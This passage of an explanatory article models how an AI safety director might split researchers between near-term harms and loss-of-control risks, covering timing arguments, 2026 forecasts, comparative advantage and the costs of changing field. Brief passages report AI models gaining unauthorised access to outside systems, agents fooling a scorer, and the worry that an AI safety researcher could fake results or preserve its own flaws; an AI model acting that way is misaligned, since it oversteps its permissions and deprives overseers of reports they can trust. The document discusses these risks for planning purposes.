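
Ten people then have a 2.8% chance of success and 20 people have a 10.4% chance. If the director has 20 people and two equally valuable projects of this kind, she can expect 0.056 successes by splitting them equally and 0.104 by putting them all on one project. With 200 people, she should staff both projects fully. The best policy for a small institute can therefore be wrong for a large one, even when both have the same values.

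Such models can be sensitive to their assumptions. According to a research page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and a colleague found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's model, and in a similar one by Michael Strevens, led to qualitatively different behaviour. The director can trust a result more if it holds when the shape of the curve changes.

**The inputs are guesses.** *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) calculates how to reallocate funding among researchers, but mostly within broad fields such as medicine or engineering, because the effects on other people's work probably vary greatly between fields. The director has to compare across problems anyway, so she should check what happens if her guesses are wrong.

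| Rate she assumes from near-term to long-term | True rate | Near-term staff she chooses | Best near-term staff | Loss, in researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 100 | 28 | 70 |

The loss is the number of researchers she could do without if she split the rest correctly. In this example, the loss is twice as large when she assumes a spillover that doesn't exist as when she misses one that does. The loss in the last row is far larger because she has left nobody on the problem that matters most to her, so she should want much stronger evidence before emptying a team than before moving five people. If she thinks rates of 0 and 0.5 are equally likely, the best near-term team has about 32 people, close to the 33 she would get from the average rate of 0.25.

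**The same benefit can be counted twice.** Suppose the director raises the near-term weight from 1 to 1.5 because near-term work also helps prevent catastrophes, and then adds a spillover rate of 0.5 for the same reason. The formula gives 67 near-term researchers instead of 50. She can include the benefit in the weight or the spillover rate, but not both. Double counting can easily happen with misinformation if its weight already reflects its role as a risk factor.

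Double counting can also happen between people. If the privacy and security teams would each build the same monitoring tool, the loss-of-control team benefits only once. The first few near-term researchers may also provide most of the help. Suppose each of the first 20 has a spillover rate of 0.5 and the rest have none. The long-term problem then gets the equivalent of ten extra researchers, however far the near-term team grows beyond 20. The best near-term team has 27 or 28 people, far fewer than the 50 that a constant rate of 0.5 implies. Before moving a researcher, the director should ask what that person's work would add to the other problem, because the team's average spillover may be much higher.

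## Adjusting the split for when each risk may arrive

The calculations so far don't account for when each risk may arrive. A chatbot may be leaking someone's records this week, while a system that could escape human control might arrive in 2027 or in 2060. If the director has decades, she can recruit and train people before they start on the hardest problems, but if she has only two years, most of those recruits will be ready too late.

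### Ord's case for building the field first

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that early work should mostly build the field and set its direction, while most work on specific problems should wait.

Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought that specific research done straight away might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

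Other work is more useful when it happens early. Correcting a mistaken direction saves more effort while the field is still small. People trained early can use their skills for longer, and an early hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in stages, each building on the last, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He still wanted some early technical research, to check that the risk was credible and to give new recruits and academics something concrete to join.

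This advice depended on when he expected advanced AI to arrive. In the survey he relied on, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for recruits to contribute. A researcher might spend one year recruiting two people, each of whom then needs two years of training. If the dangerous system arrives after 25 years, the recruits will have done 44 researcher-years of work by then. If it arrives after three years, they will have done none, and the recruiter should have spent the year on research. Recruiting and research produce the same amount of work if the system arrives after three and a half years.

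### Cotton-Barratt's case for early scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that only people working now can help if AI arrives early, while a later generation can help if it arrives late. Suppose researchers will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work before AI arrives if it comes early, and 10,000 if it comes late. In the late case, somebody else would probably do any easy project the director takes on today, so her effort adds one more project at the end of a long list. If returns are logarithmic, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the early case.

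He counted AI as early if it arrived within 20 years, so by 2035, and as later if it took 20 to 70 years. His first model multiplies three ratios:

**value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for later AI = P × N × R**

The second model, explained below, uses a fourth ratio, H. The estimates came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. Eight of them estimated P after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without a discussion.

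| Ratio | Meaning | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Probability that AI arrives early ÷ probability that it arrives later | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| N | How relevant today's work will be to early AI ÷ how relevant it will be to later AI | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| R | All the work people will have done on later AI by its deadline ÷ the same for early AI | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| H | Work already done on later AI ÷ work already done on early AI | 1–10 | 3 |

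Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early AI looked much less likely, but work on it was still about three times as valuable because fewer people would have time to do such work before it arrived.

This assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. The second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. If the director adds 1% to the work done so far, the total will still be 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that is. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work is worth the same on either problem. A single researcher adds a larger percentage to the problem with less past work, so the ratio becomes

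**P × H = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66**

Under this model, work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and he weakly favoured more work on early scenarios. He also suspected that people avoided such work because twenty years spent on something improbable would probably look wasted afterwards.

He acknowledged that the inputs were rough. Using the lowest estimate of every ratio and then the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for the first model and 0.17 to 17 for the second.

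### One risk at two dates

In these models, early AI and later AI are two possible arrival dates for the same long-term risk. The director can therefore use the 3.3 figure to divide her long-term team between methods for agents like today's and research on systems that may work quite differently. The figure doesn't compare present harms with catastrophe, so she can't use it to decide whether to move people between loss of control and privacy.

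An early arrival date can lower the value of her near-term team's work as well as that of slow long-term projects. A repair to biased hiring software might take a year to build. The repair would then provide nine years of benefit if the software stayed in use for ten years, but only one if much more capable AI replaced it after two. An early arrival date therefore doesn't automatically justify moving the privacy team to loss of control.

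### Redoing the sums

The probability ratio is the input that has changed most obviously since 2015. If early and later arrival are now equally likely, P is 1, and with the other medians unchanged the models give

- first model: 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15
- second model: 1 × 3 = 3

Work on early AI is now more valuable in both models. The two kinds of work would be equally valuable if P were 1 ÷ 15, or about 0.07, in the first model and 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33, in the second. In terms of probability, the director should favour early scenarios under both models if she gives them more than a 25% chance, and under neither if she gives them less than about 6%.

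The result at P = 1 is fairly robust to disagreement among the original estimators. Of the 25 ways to pair one person's estimate of N with another's estimate of R, only the lowest (0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7) favours later AI. No estimate of H favours later AI in the second model.

But the other three inputs have changed too:

- N has probably risen, because researchers can now experiment on agents that may be direct predecessors of the dangerous systems.
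- R could be far above 10 if later scenarios leave time for AI systems to do safety research themselves.
- H has probably fallen. Many of the researchers who have joined since 2015 study language models, so early AI may now have had more work than later AI of a different design. If H is 0.5, the second model gives 0.5 even when P is 1, and later AI wins again.

So the first model has become a stronger argument for early scenarios, while the second is less clear than the figure of 3 suggests.

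### What forecasters now expect

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the earliest dates, and a panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest. The March estimate from the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, which survives in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, falls between them.

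| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | As above |
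| Metaculus, March | A single general system that passes a set of tests | Median September 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 | Arrival before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |

The Metaculus tests include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, according to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In October 2025 the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of June 2033, but the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

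Definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to build as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it about two decades earlier. Their forecast is also several months newer. The biggest reason for their forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier.

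METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even using their most aggressive model.

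This relies heavily on one report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August another member, Brendan Halstead, gave that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. By November he and his colleagues all expected the harder milestone in 2027.

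In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues for a slower forecast. He says that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released data in the same detail. The fast forecast relies on data from one company and the slow one on data from two others, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

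Forecasters' track records give some reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. One of those leaders, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, now expects human-level AI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also admits that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

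How these dates affect P depends on where the director draws the line between early and later. If she draws it at 2039, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give odds of 25 to 75, so P is 0.33, the break-even point in the second model. Even this slow forecast gives some reason to take early scenarios seriously. If she draws the line at the end of 2027, the 35–65% range puts P between 0.5 and 1.9, though a deadline about a year away would also change N, R and H.

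She can apply the dates more directly to individual projects. A three-year project achieves little if the system it was meant to control arrives after one year. Someone who sees a 50% chance of the system arriving before 2028 should value that project at no more than about half what it would be worth with unlimited time, but should hardly discount it if they accept the experts' dates instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the decisive events come later. For the director, this means choosing some projects that could help within a year and some whose benefits would take a decade.

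### AI systems as future safety researchers

The work of Ord's nearsighted researcher lost value partly because later tools would make it easier. Those tools may now include AI models that do research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* looked at whether AI models could help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models smarter than the people checking them.

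In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader test, in which its model Claude looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Claude improved the target score for all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on safety tests withheld from the search and on Petri, a tool that tests a model through simulated adversarial conversations. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had used.

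For deception, Anthropic also measured how much of the gap to a perfect score Claude and human researchers each closed. Claude closed 85% and the humans closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, Claude would raise its score to 94 and the humans would raise it to 68. Claude repeatedly tested and revised its methods, so the difference may partly reflect how many attempts each side made. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product.

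The study gives the director a reason to postpone some human work. Suppose people will do 5,000 researcher-years of safety work before a dangerous system arrives, and AI researchers will add the equivalent of 45,000 more. If returns are logarithmic, one more human year is then worth a tenth of what it would be without the AI researchers. If Claude can find a better training method next year using some computing time, a person who spends this year looking for one may add very little.

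But those 45,000 researcher-years of work have to be done before the danger arrives, and the systems able to do them may be the ones that pose it. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that it would be extremely bad to let a misaligned one design its successors. People need to know whether such a system is doing honest safety work before they rely on it. A system trying to preserve its own flaws could report a method that passes every test without fixing anything.

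AI can also make human work more valuable. A safety project might take ten weeks, nine for finding and testing a method and one for a person to check that the result means what it seems to mean. If AI does the first nine weeks' work almost instantly, the person can check ten projects in the time one used to take. Without anyone able to check, the institute wouldn't know which of the ten results to trust.

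Waiting makes the most sense where a good score already exists. Claude had benchmarks to aim at, but no accepted benchmark measures whether a much stronger agent would evade its operators. The Hugging Face agents also showed how hard AI will work to fool a scorer. Human researchers are therefore probably most useful now designing tests that are hard to cheat, looking for problems that no test covers, and checking the work of AI researchers. This is close to what Ord meant by setting direction, but with a much shorter deadline.

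The same reasoning applies to some present harms. Sycophancy and jailbreaks were among Claude's ten problems, and privacy leaks and some kinds of bias also have usable tests. AI may soon do much of the work of finding technical fixes for these harms. Her near-term researchers could then spend more time checking whether the tests match what happens to real patients or job applicants, and getting companies to adopt the fixes.

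### When to calculate again

On 5 November the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The release of that analysis is one of several events that should prompt the director to redo her calculation.

| Event | What changes |
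| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's analysis confirms or contradicts METR's estimate | P rises or falls |
| Outside assessors find the same acceleration at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | P rises, and Naam's objection weakens |
| Companies or governments agree to slow development | The fastest forecasts no longer apply, so slower projects and recruiting gain value |
| 2027 ends without AI that can replace a company's researchers | P falls, and the methods behind the earliest forecasts lose credibility |
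| AI researchers solve a safety problem that had no ready-made score, and outsiders confirm it | Human work on specific fixes loses value |
| Someone catches an AI researcher faking a safety result | Human checking gains value |
| A large funder enters or leaves the field | R changes, and H follows as the work accumulates |

She doesn't always need to change her plan when her forecast changes. If P falls from 1 to 0.5 and her other inputs stay at their 2015 medians, the models give 7.5 and 1.5, which both still favour early scenarios. If P falls to 0.2, they give 3 and 0.6. Only the first favours early scenarios, so she has to decide how much her institute's work attracts more people to the field.

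## Assigning individual researchers

Once the director has planned for 25 people on near-term risks and 75 on long-term ones, she still has to choose who works on which. Researchers were interchangeable in her formulas, but someone who is excellent at finding privacy leaks may be mediocre at designing tests for deceptive agents. She also has to consider how much time people lose when they change subjects, and whether anyone is free to supervise them.

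### Two people and two posts

The director has one open post in each field and two candidates, A and B. The table shows how much useful work each would do in a year, in invented units.

| Candidate | In the near-term post | In the long-term post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 2 |

A is better at both jobs, but the two researchers produce more in total if she does the long-term work and B does the near-term work. The total is then 8 + 6 = 14 units. If A took the near-term post, where her own output is highest, B would have to do the long-term work, and the total would be 10 + 2 = 12.

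Economists explain this by comparative advantage. The person with a comparative advantage in one kind of work is the one who gives up the least of the other kind to do it. For each unit of long-term work, A gives up 1.25 units of near-term work (10 ÷ 8) and B gives up 3 (6 ÷ 2). A therefore has the comparative advantage in long-term work, even though she is also the better near-term researcher.

The totals of 14 and 12 assume that a unit of near-term work is worth as much as a unit of long-term work. If a near-term unit is worth v long-term units, the first arrangement is worth 8 + 6v and the reverse is worth 10v + 2, so the reverse is better when v is above 1.5. The threshold is 1.5 because A produces six more units than B in long-term work and four more in near-term work, and at v = 1.5 those four near-term units are worth six long-term units.

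The ratios of 1.25 and 3 don't change with v, so they can't show this reversal. They would be enough if people could divide their time freely. A could then spend a quarter of her time producing two long-term units and the rest producing 7.5 near-term units, while B produced six more near-term units. At any v, this beats having A work only on near-term risks and B only on long-term ones. With one full-time post in each field, the director should instead compare A's lead over B in each.

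She still has to decide how many posts to open in each field. At v = 1, two near-term posts would produce 16 units, more than either arrangement, but nobody new would work on the long-term problem. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weights and how fast returns diminish. If she has already found the best split and there are no spillovers, an extra unit of work is worth about the same in either field, so v should be close to 1.

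With more candidates and a fixed number of posts, she can give each person a score:

**score = v × near-term output − long-term output**

The people with the highest scores get the near-term posts. Here are four candidates for two posts in each field, with v = 1.

| Candidate | Near-term output | Long-term output | Score | Post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | Near-term |
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | Near-term |
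| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | Long-term |
| D | 3 | 4 | −1 | Long-term |

The total is 25 units, the most any arrangement can produce. A's abilities haven't changed, but she has moved to near-term work because C and D lose less than she would by working on long-term risks. To work out her comparative advantage, a researcher therefore has to know who else is available as well as what she can do herself.

### What it costs to change field

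If A already works on near-term risks and B on long-term ones, the director can get the extra two units a year only by moving both. Studies of other sciences suggest that such moves can be expensive.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. They scored each paper by comparing the journals in its reference list with the journals the same researcher had cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals and 1 means no overlap. Of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it.

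Researchers may change subject because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside shocks, including the Covid-19 pandemic, that drew researchers into new subjects or pushed them out of old ones, and still found a substantial penalty. But citations partly measure reputation, and an opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames the incentives of science for the problem. If readers overlook good work by newcomers, a manager who reads the work herself can ignore some of the penalty.

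In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. He used data from the NIH, which sometimes sets aside money for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic and looked at who applied. Similarity affected who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

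Myers used these choices to estimate how much grant money it would take for scientists to change direction. In an earlier account of the study, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), he estimated that a 30% change would take roughly $4 million in expected grants, while a typical competition offered $2 million to $3 million in total. He also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

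The $4 million is research money for a laboratory, so it doesn't mean that the director would have to pay an employee that much to change teams, but it suggests that scientists strongly prefer to stay near what they know. Myers also found that the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The director might therefore do better to advertise a new post and see who wants it than to assign somebody.

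Moving to a new subject early in a career seems to carry a smaller penalty than moving later, but still some penalty. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large US university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was changing subject. They measured the distance between the old and new subjects and controlled for grades, test scores and other differences between applicants.

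| Outcome | Difference for an average change of subject |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of admission | 0.8 percentage points lower, from a base of 15% |
| Rate of graduating at any given time | 10.7% lower |
| Early publications and citations | No clear difference |

The admission penalty is about as large as the penalty for having a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but that result wasn't statistically significant on the main measure.

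None of these studies looked specifically at moves between near-term and long-term AI safety. Myers studied biomedical scientists with established research programmes, who have more to lose than someone two years out of university. Newcomers to AI safety also have less to catch up on, because many of its methods are only a few years old. The old and new work are often similar, too. An engineer who moves from testing chatbots for privacy leaks to monitoring agents for sabotage can keep most of her tools, and many researchers in the co-authorship study already worked on both safety and ethics. For a move like the engineer's, the penalty is probably much smaller than the one reported in *Nature*, but a move from machine learning to government policy could be as hard as any in those studies.

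The director can include the cost by working out how long a move takes to pay for itself:

**break-even time = output lost during the move ÷ extra output per year afterwards**

If A and B each lose three months while they learn their new jobs, A loses two units (a quarter of 8) and B loses 1.5 (a quarter of 6). The better arrangement produces two more units a year, so it takes 3.5 ÷ 2 = 1.75 years to make up the lost work. Someone who expects the decisive AI systems to arrive within a year should leave both where they are.

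### Too many fellows for the supervisors

Newcomers usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which they do a project with a mentor. People who run these programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to finish in 2026. The 2025 headcount included only about 600 technical researchers, so one year's fellows may outnumber the staff they hope to join, even if that count was too low.

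They can't all get jobs, partly because somebody has to supervise them. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations told MATS that a major limit on their growth was the number of senior people who could supervise others. Many can't afford to train a beginner, so they hire only people who need little guidance. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. (Some larger organisations did have supervisors to spare but couldn't get approval for new posts.)

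If a quarter of those 600 researchers could supervise, and each took on three newcomers a year, the field would have room for 450 new people, about a fifth of the year's fellows. The quarter and the three are both invented figures.

The shortage also changes the value of moving a senior researcher. Say she does four units of work herself and supervises four juniors, who each produce five units with her help and two without it. In another team she could do ten units herself. Her own output would rise by six units, but the juniors' total would fall by twelve, so the institute would lose six. Before moving her, the director needs someone else who can supervise the juniors.

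Supervisors are not the only people in short supply:

- **Security.** Nearly half of the AI company vacancies on a job board run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked for information-security skills, but few programmes teach them with AI safety in mind.
- **Policy.** Employers want people who understand both the technology and how a government works. MATS' interviewees said that people mostly learn the second part by working in one.
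- **Operations and management.** Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who are qualified. About seven programmes train people for these jobs, with around 300 fellows in 2026.

Most of this evidence comes from field-building organisations, which have reasons to see shortages. Some of the figures on operations staff appeared in an announcement of a new programme to train them. Applicants counted as qualified there only if they were committed to AI safety and already knew the field fairly well, so an employer willing to teach newcomers might find more candidates among the hundreds who apply. MATS Research describes its report as a summary of impressions and spoke to fewer people about policy than about technical work. But several of these organisations train researchers, so saying that there are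 too few jobs for beginners is somewhat against their interest.

The shortage of beginners' jobs may get worse. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when an AI tool has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS made similar forecasts in 2024 but hasn't formally checked how accurate they were.

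### What happens if someone declines the job

A researcher who takes a job adds less than she produces in it, because someone else might have done it almost as well. The runner-up does something else instead, so a full comparison includes both people's work.

In this invented example, the researcher would produce ten units in a loss-of-control post or six in a privacy post. The runner-up would produce eight in the loss-of-control post or five in another safety job. Nobody else would take the privacy post or the other safety job.

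| Situation | Total if she accepts | Total if she declines | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A qualified runner-up exists | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 1 |
| Nobody else is qualified | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Her decision matters four times as much when nobody else could do the job. If the hiring reports are right, this favours jobs in security, operations and research management over the most popular research posts. A good researcher who is an even better organiser may add more by managing four researchers than by doing research alongside them.

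This reasoning has limits. Even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well, so employers can't rank candidates precisely, and the successful candidate may be no better than the runner-up, or much better. An employer with very high standards might also leave the post empty if its first choice declines, even if dozens of people applied. A researcher can ask the hiring manager what would happen if she declined, and may get a frank answer.

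The director should apply the same test when she recruits. If she hires a supervisor away from another safety group, that group's juniors lose their supervisor. Hiring an experienced manager from outside the field avoids this, though the manager will need time to learn what the researchers do.

### Motivation and transferable skills

In the two-post example, A produces eight units of long-term work only if she is willing to do it. If she thinks talk of human extinction is mostly hype, she may do the minimum or leave. Once her output falls by a quarter, to six units, the total is 6 + 6 = 12, the same as in the reverse arrangement, so a modest loss of interest can matter as much as a large difference in skill.

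Myers' winners give some reason to expect this. They had chosen to apply and had received money to work on the new topic, yet the change in direction faded within about five years. Staff whom a manager moves against their wishes will probably drift back sooner. For example, a former fairness researcher on the loss-of-control team might keep turning her project into a study of how the monitor treats different groups of users. That could be useful, but the director should know that the team's money is still paying for fairness research.

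Enthusiasm isn't proof of a good match either. Research has more prestige in AI safety than management or operations, and fellowships mostly select for research ability. As a result, some people probably want to be researchers because they have seen few other careers. People can also become interested in a subject after they start doing well at it.

The director can avoid some of these conflicts by hiring people whose skills are useful for both kinds of work. Someone who can design tests that are hard for models to cheat on can use that skill to test for privacy leaks or sabotage. MATS' interviewees also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase and coordinate work across teams, skills needed for work in all ten of the director's categories.

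A generalist may be less good at any one thing than a specialist. Suppose a specialist produces nine units of work in her own field and three in the other, while a generalist produces seven in either. If p is the probability that the specialist's field remains the one that needs people, her expected output is 9p + 3(1 − p), which is more than seven only if p is above two thirds. Forecasts for advanced AI change every few months, so the director has a good reason to keep some generalists, but she also needs a few people who know one problem very well.

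### How Anthropic moved 150 engineers

Anthropic carried out a large reassignment in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed it on 31 August, after the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. But the effort had begun in early April, before those incidents came to light. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its new model Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and the company's staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale.

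Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. The product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer.

Nobody had to decide whether this work was near-term or long-term, because the same restrictions on access to customer data and to the models can prevent a privacy leak today and make it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model later. The engineers stayed fairly close to what they knew, since they were improving systems at the company where they already worked. The move therefore probably set them back less than the moves in the *Nature* study did, but Anthropic doesn't say how much work the engineers lost while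 they learned, or compare the result with what new security staff would have achieved.

In April, Anthropic also stopped all changes to its training environments (the tasks on which its models learn) for about a month. It asked the people who had built each environment to test and repair it while other teams rebuilt the underlying software. This division of labor makes sense because the builders already know what each task should reward. During the freeze, the company found problems in over 10% of the environments. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. Adding people to a task won't help much if they don't have the time or skill to judge what they find.

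Reassigning 150 extra people made many systems safer but left a serious gap. By Anthropic's own account, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents the company reported in July happened in an outside evaluator's environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open.

By contrast, a restructuring at OpenAI that August reportedly ended the team that assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's members may continue its work elsewhere in the company, but a manager who spreads specialists across other teams should name someone who is still responsible for the original problem.

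### A procedure for a researcher

1. Write down the jobs you could realistically get, including your present one, and estimate what you would achieve in each over the next two years. Subtract the time you would need to learn.
2. For each job, ask who would do it if you declined and what that person would do otherwise. Give more weight to a job that would stay empty.
3. Find out who would supervise you and how many other people they supervise. A slightly less interesting project with an available supervisor is often the better choice for a beginner.
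4. Try the work before you commit. Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials, which are long enough to learn whether you like the daily work, though even a three-month fellowship may not show whether you can work independently.
5. Ask someone in the new field to judge the result. If it is good, their recommendation may also help you get the job.

Slow progress in the first weeks is normal. It is a worse sign if you still can't choose your next experiment without help after several months, keep steering the project back to your old subject, or like telling people about the work more than doing it. If your supervisor cancels most of your meetings, the problem may be the position rather than the field, so it makes sense to look for a better supervisor before giving up on the field.

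### A procedure for a manager

1. Decide how many posts each problem should have before you discuss names. Otherwise a popular researcher's preferences can end up setting the budget.
2. Estimate what each person would produce in each post, including the effect on anyone they supervise. Use work you have seen where possible. Then rank people by the difference between the two fields.
3. Ask people what they want to do, and lower your estimates for work they would do reluctantly.
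4. Work out the break-even time for each move. Leave people where they are if it is longer than you expect the need to last, or if the gain is smaller than the likely error in your estimates.
5. Start with volunteers whose skills are close to the new work. For a temporary move, agree in advance what they have to finish before they go back.
6. Check both teams after about three months. The old team may have lost more than you expected.

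A move has probably failed if the person's output is still falling after the learning period, or if colleagues quietly redo the work. Juniors who wait weeks for advice suggest that you moved a supervisor you couldn't spare. If several people struggle in the same post, the fault may lie in the post, which may combine jobs that few people can do together or have a supervisor with too many staff. When someone asks to return to their old field, it helps to find out early whether they dislike the subject or only the project, since a new project is much less disruptive than a second change of field.
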